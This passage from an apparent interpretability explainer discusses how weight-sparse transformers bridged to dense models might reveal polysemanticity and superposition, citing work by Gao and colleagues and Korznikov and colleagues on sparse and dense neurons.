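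When sparse and dense models make the same mistake, they may be using the same method. Gao and colleagues used a sparse circuit to predict an attack with long lists, and the attack also fooled dense models. Dense models also have fairly small circuits when measured in MLP neurons instead of residual channels, so their computation may be less tangled than their residual streams suggest. But any similarity probably does not extend to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found reliable descriptions for a far smaller share of the weights in dense models than in sparse ones.

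### Polysemanticity in the dense model

A readable sparse model cannot by itself show whether a dense model's channels are monosemantic, however good the bridge between the two models is. Rotating the dense model's residual stream would change the mixture of concepts each channel carries. But the encoder could undo any such rotation and the decoder could apply it, leaving all three loss terms unchanged.

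The decoder could help researchers count concepts, though. It assigns each sparse channel a direction in the dense stream, so they could count how many sparse channels account for, say, 80% of a dense channel's variation. Comparing this with the count for random directions would show whether dense channels are any cleaner. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridged models to study superposition, but they have not published such a count.

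Such a count would be too low if a sparse channel stood for two unrelated concepts, and too high if several sparse channels stood for the same concept. The sparse model may also have too few channels, in which case many of a dense model's rarer concepts would have to share a sparse channel or go missing.

Korznikov and colleagues did a similar count for MLP neurons, in the experiment where each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. They also found that a dense neuron's incoming and outgoing weights resembled a weighted average of those sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons. A sparse model can therefore help explain what a polysemantic unit is made of.

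But Korznikov and colleagues trained the dense layer to imitate the sparse one, so they knew the sparse features were the right ones to look for. A bridge works in the opposite direction, starting from a dense model whose features nobody knows. In the same study, a sparse autoencoder trying to recover the sparse layer's features from its output left only 3.8% of the variation unexplained, yet the average similarity between a true feature's direction and the closest one it found was 0.47. A transcoder, which had to reproduce the layer's computation, reached 0.71. Bridges have a similar advantage over ordinary sparse autoencoders because they must preserve the dense model's predictions. Even so, a small error would not prove that they had found the dense model's own features.

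Gao and colleagues also propose saving compute by training bridged sparse models only on text about a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusals. This might reveal how a dense model handles that subject, but not which unrelated concepts its channels also represent.
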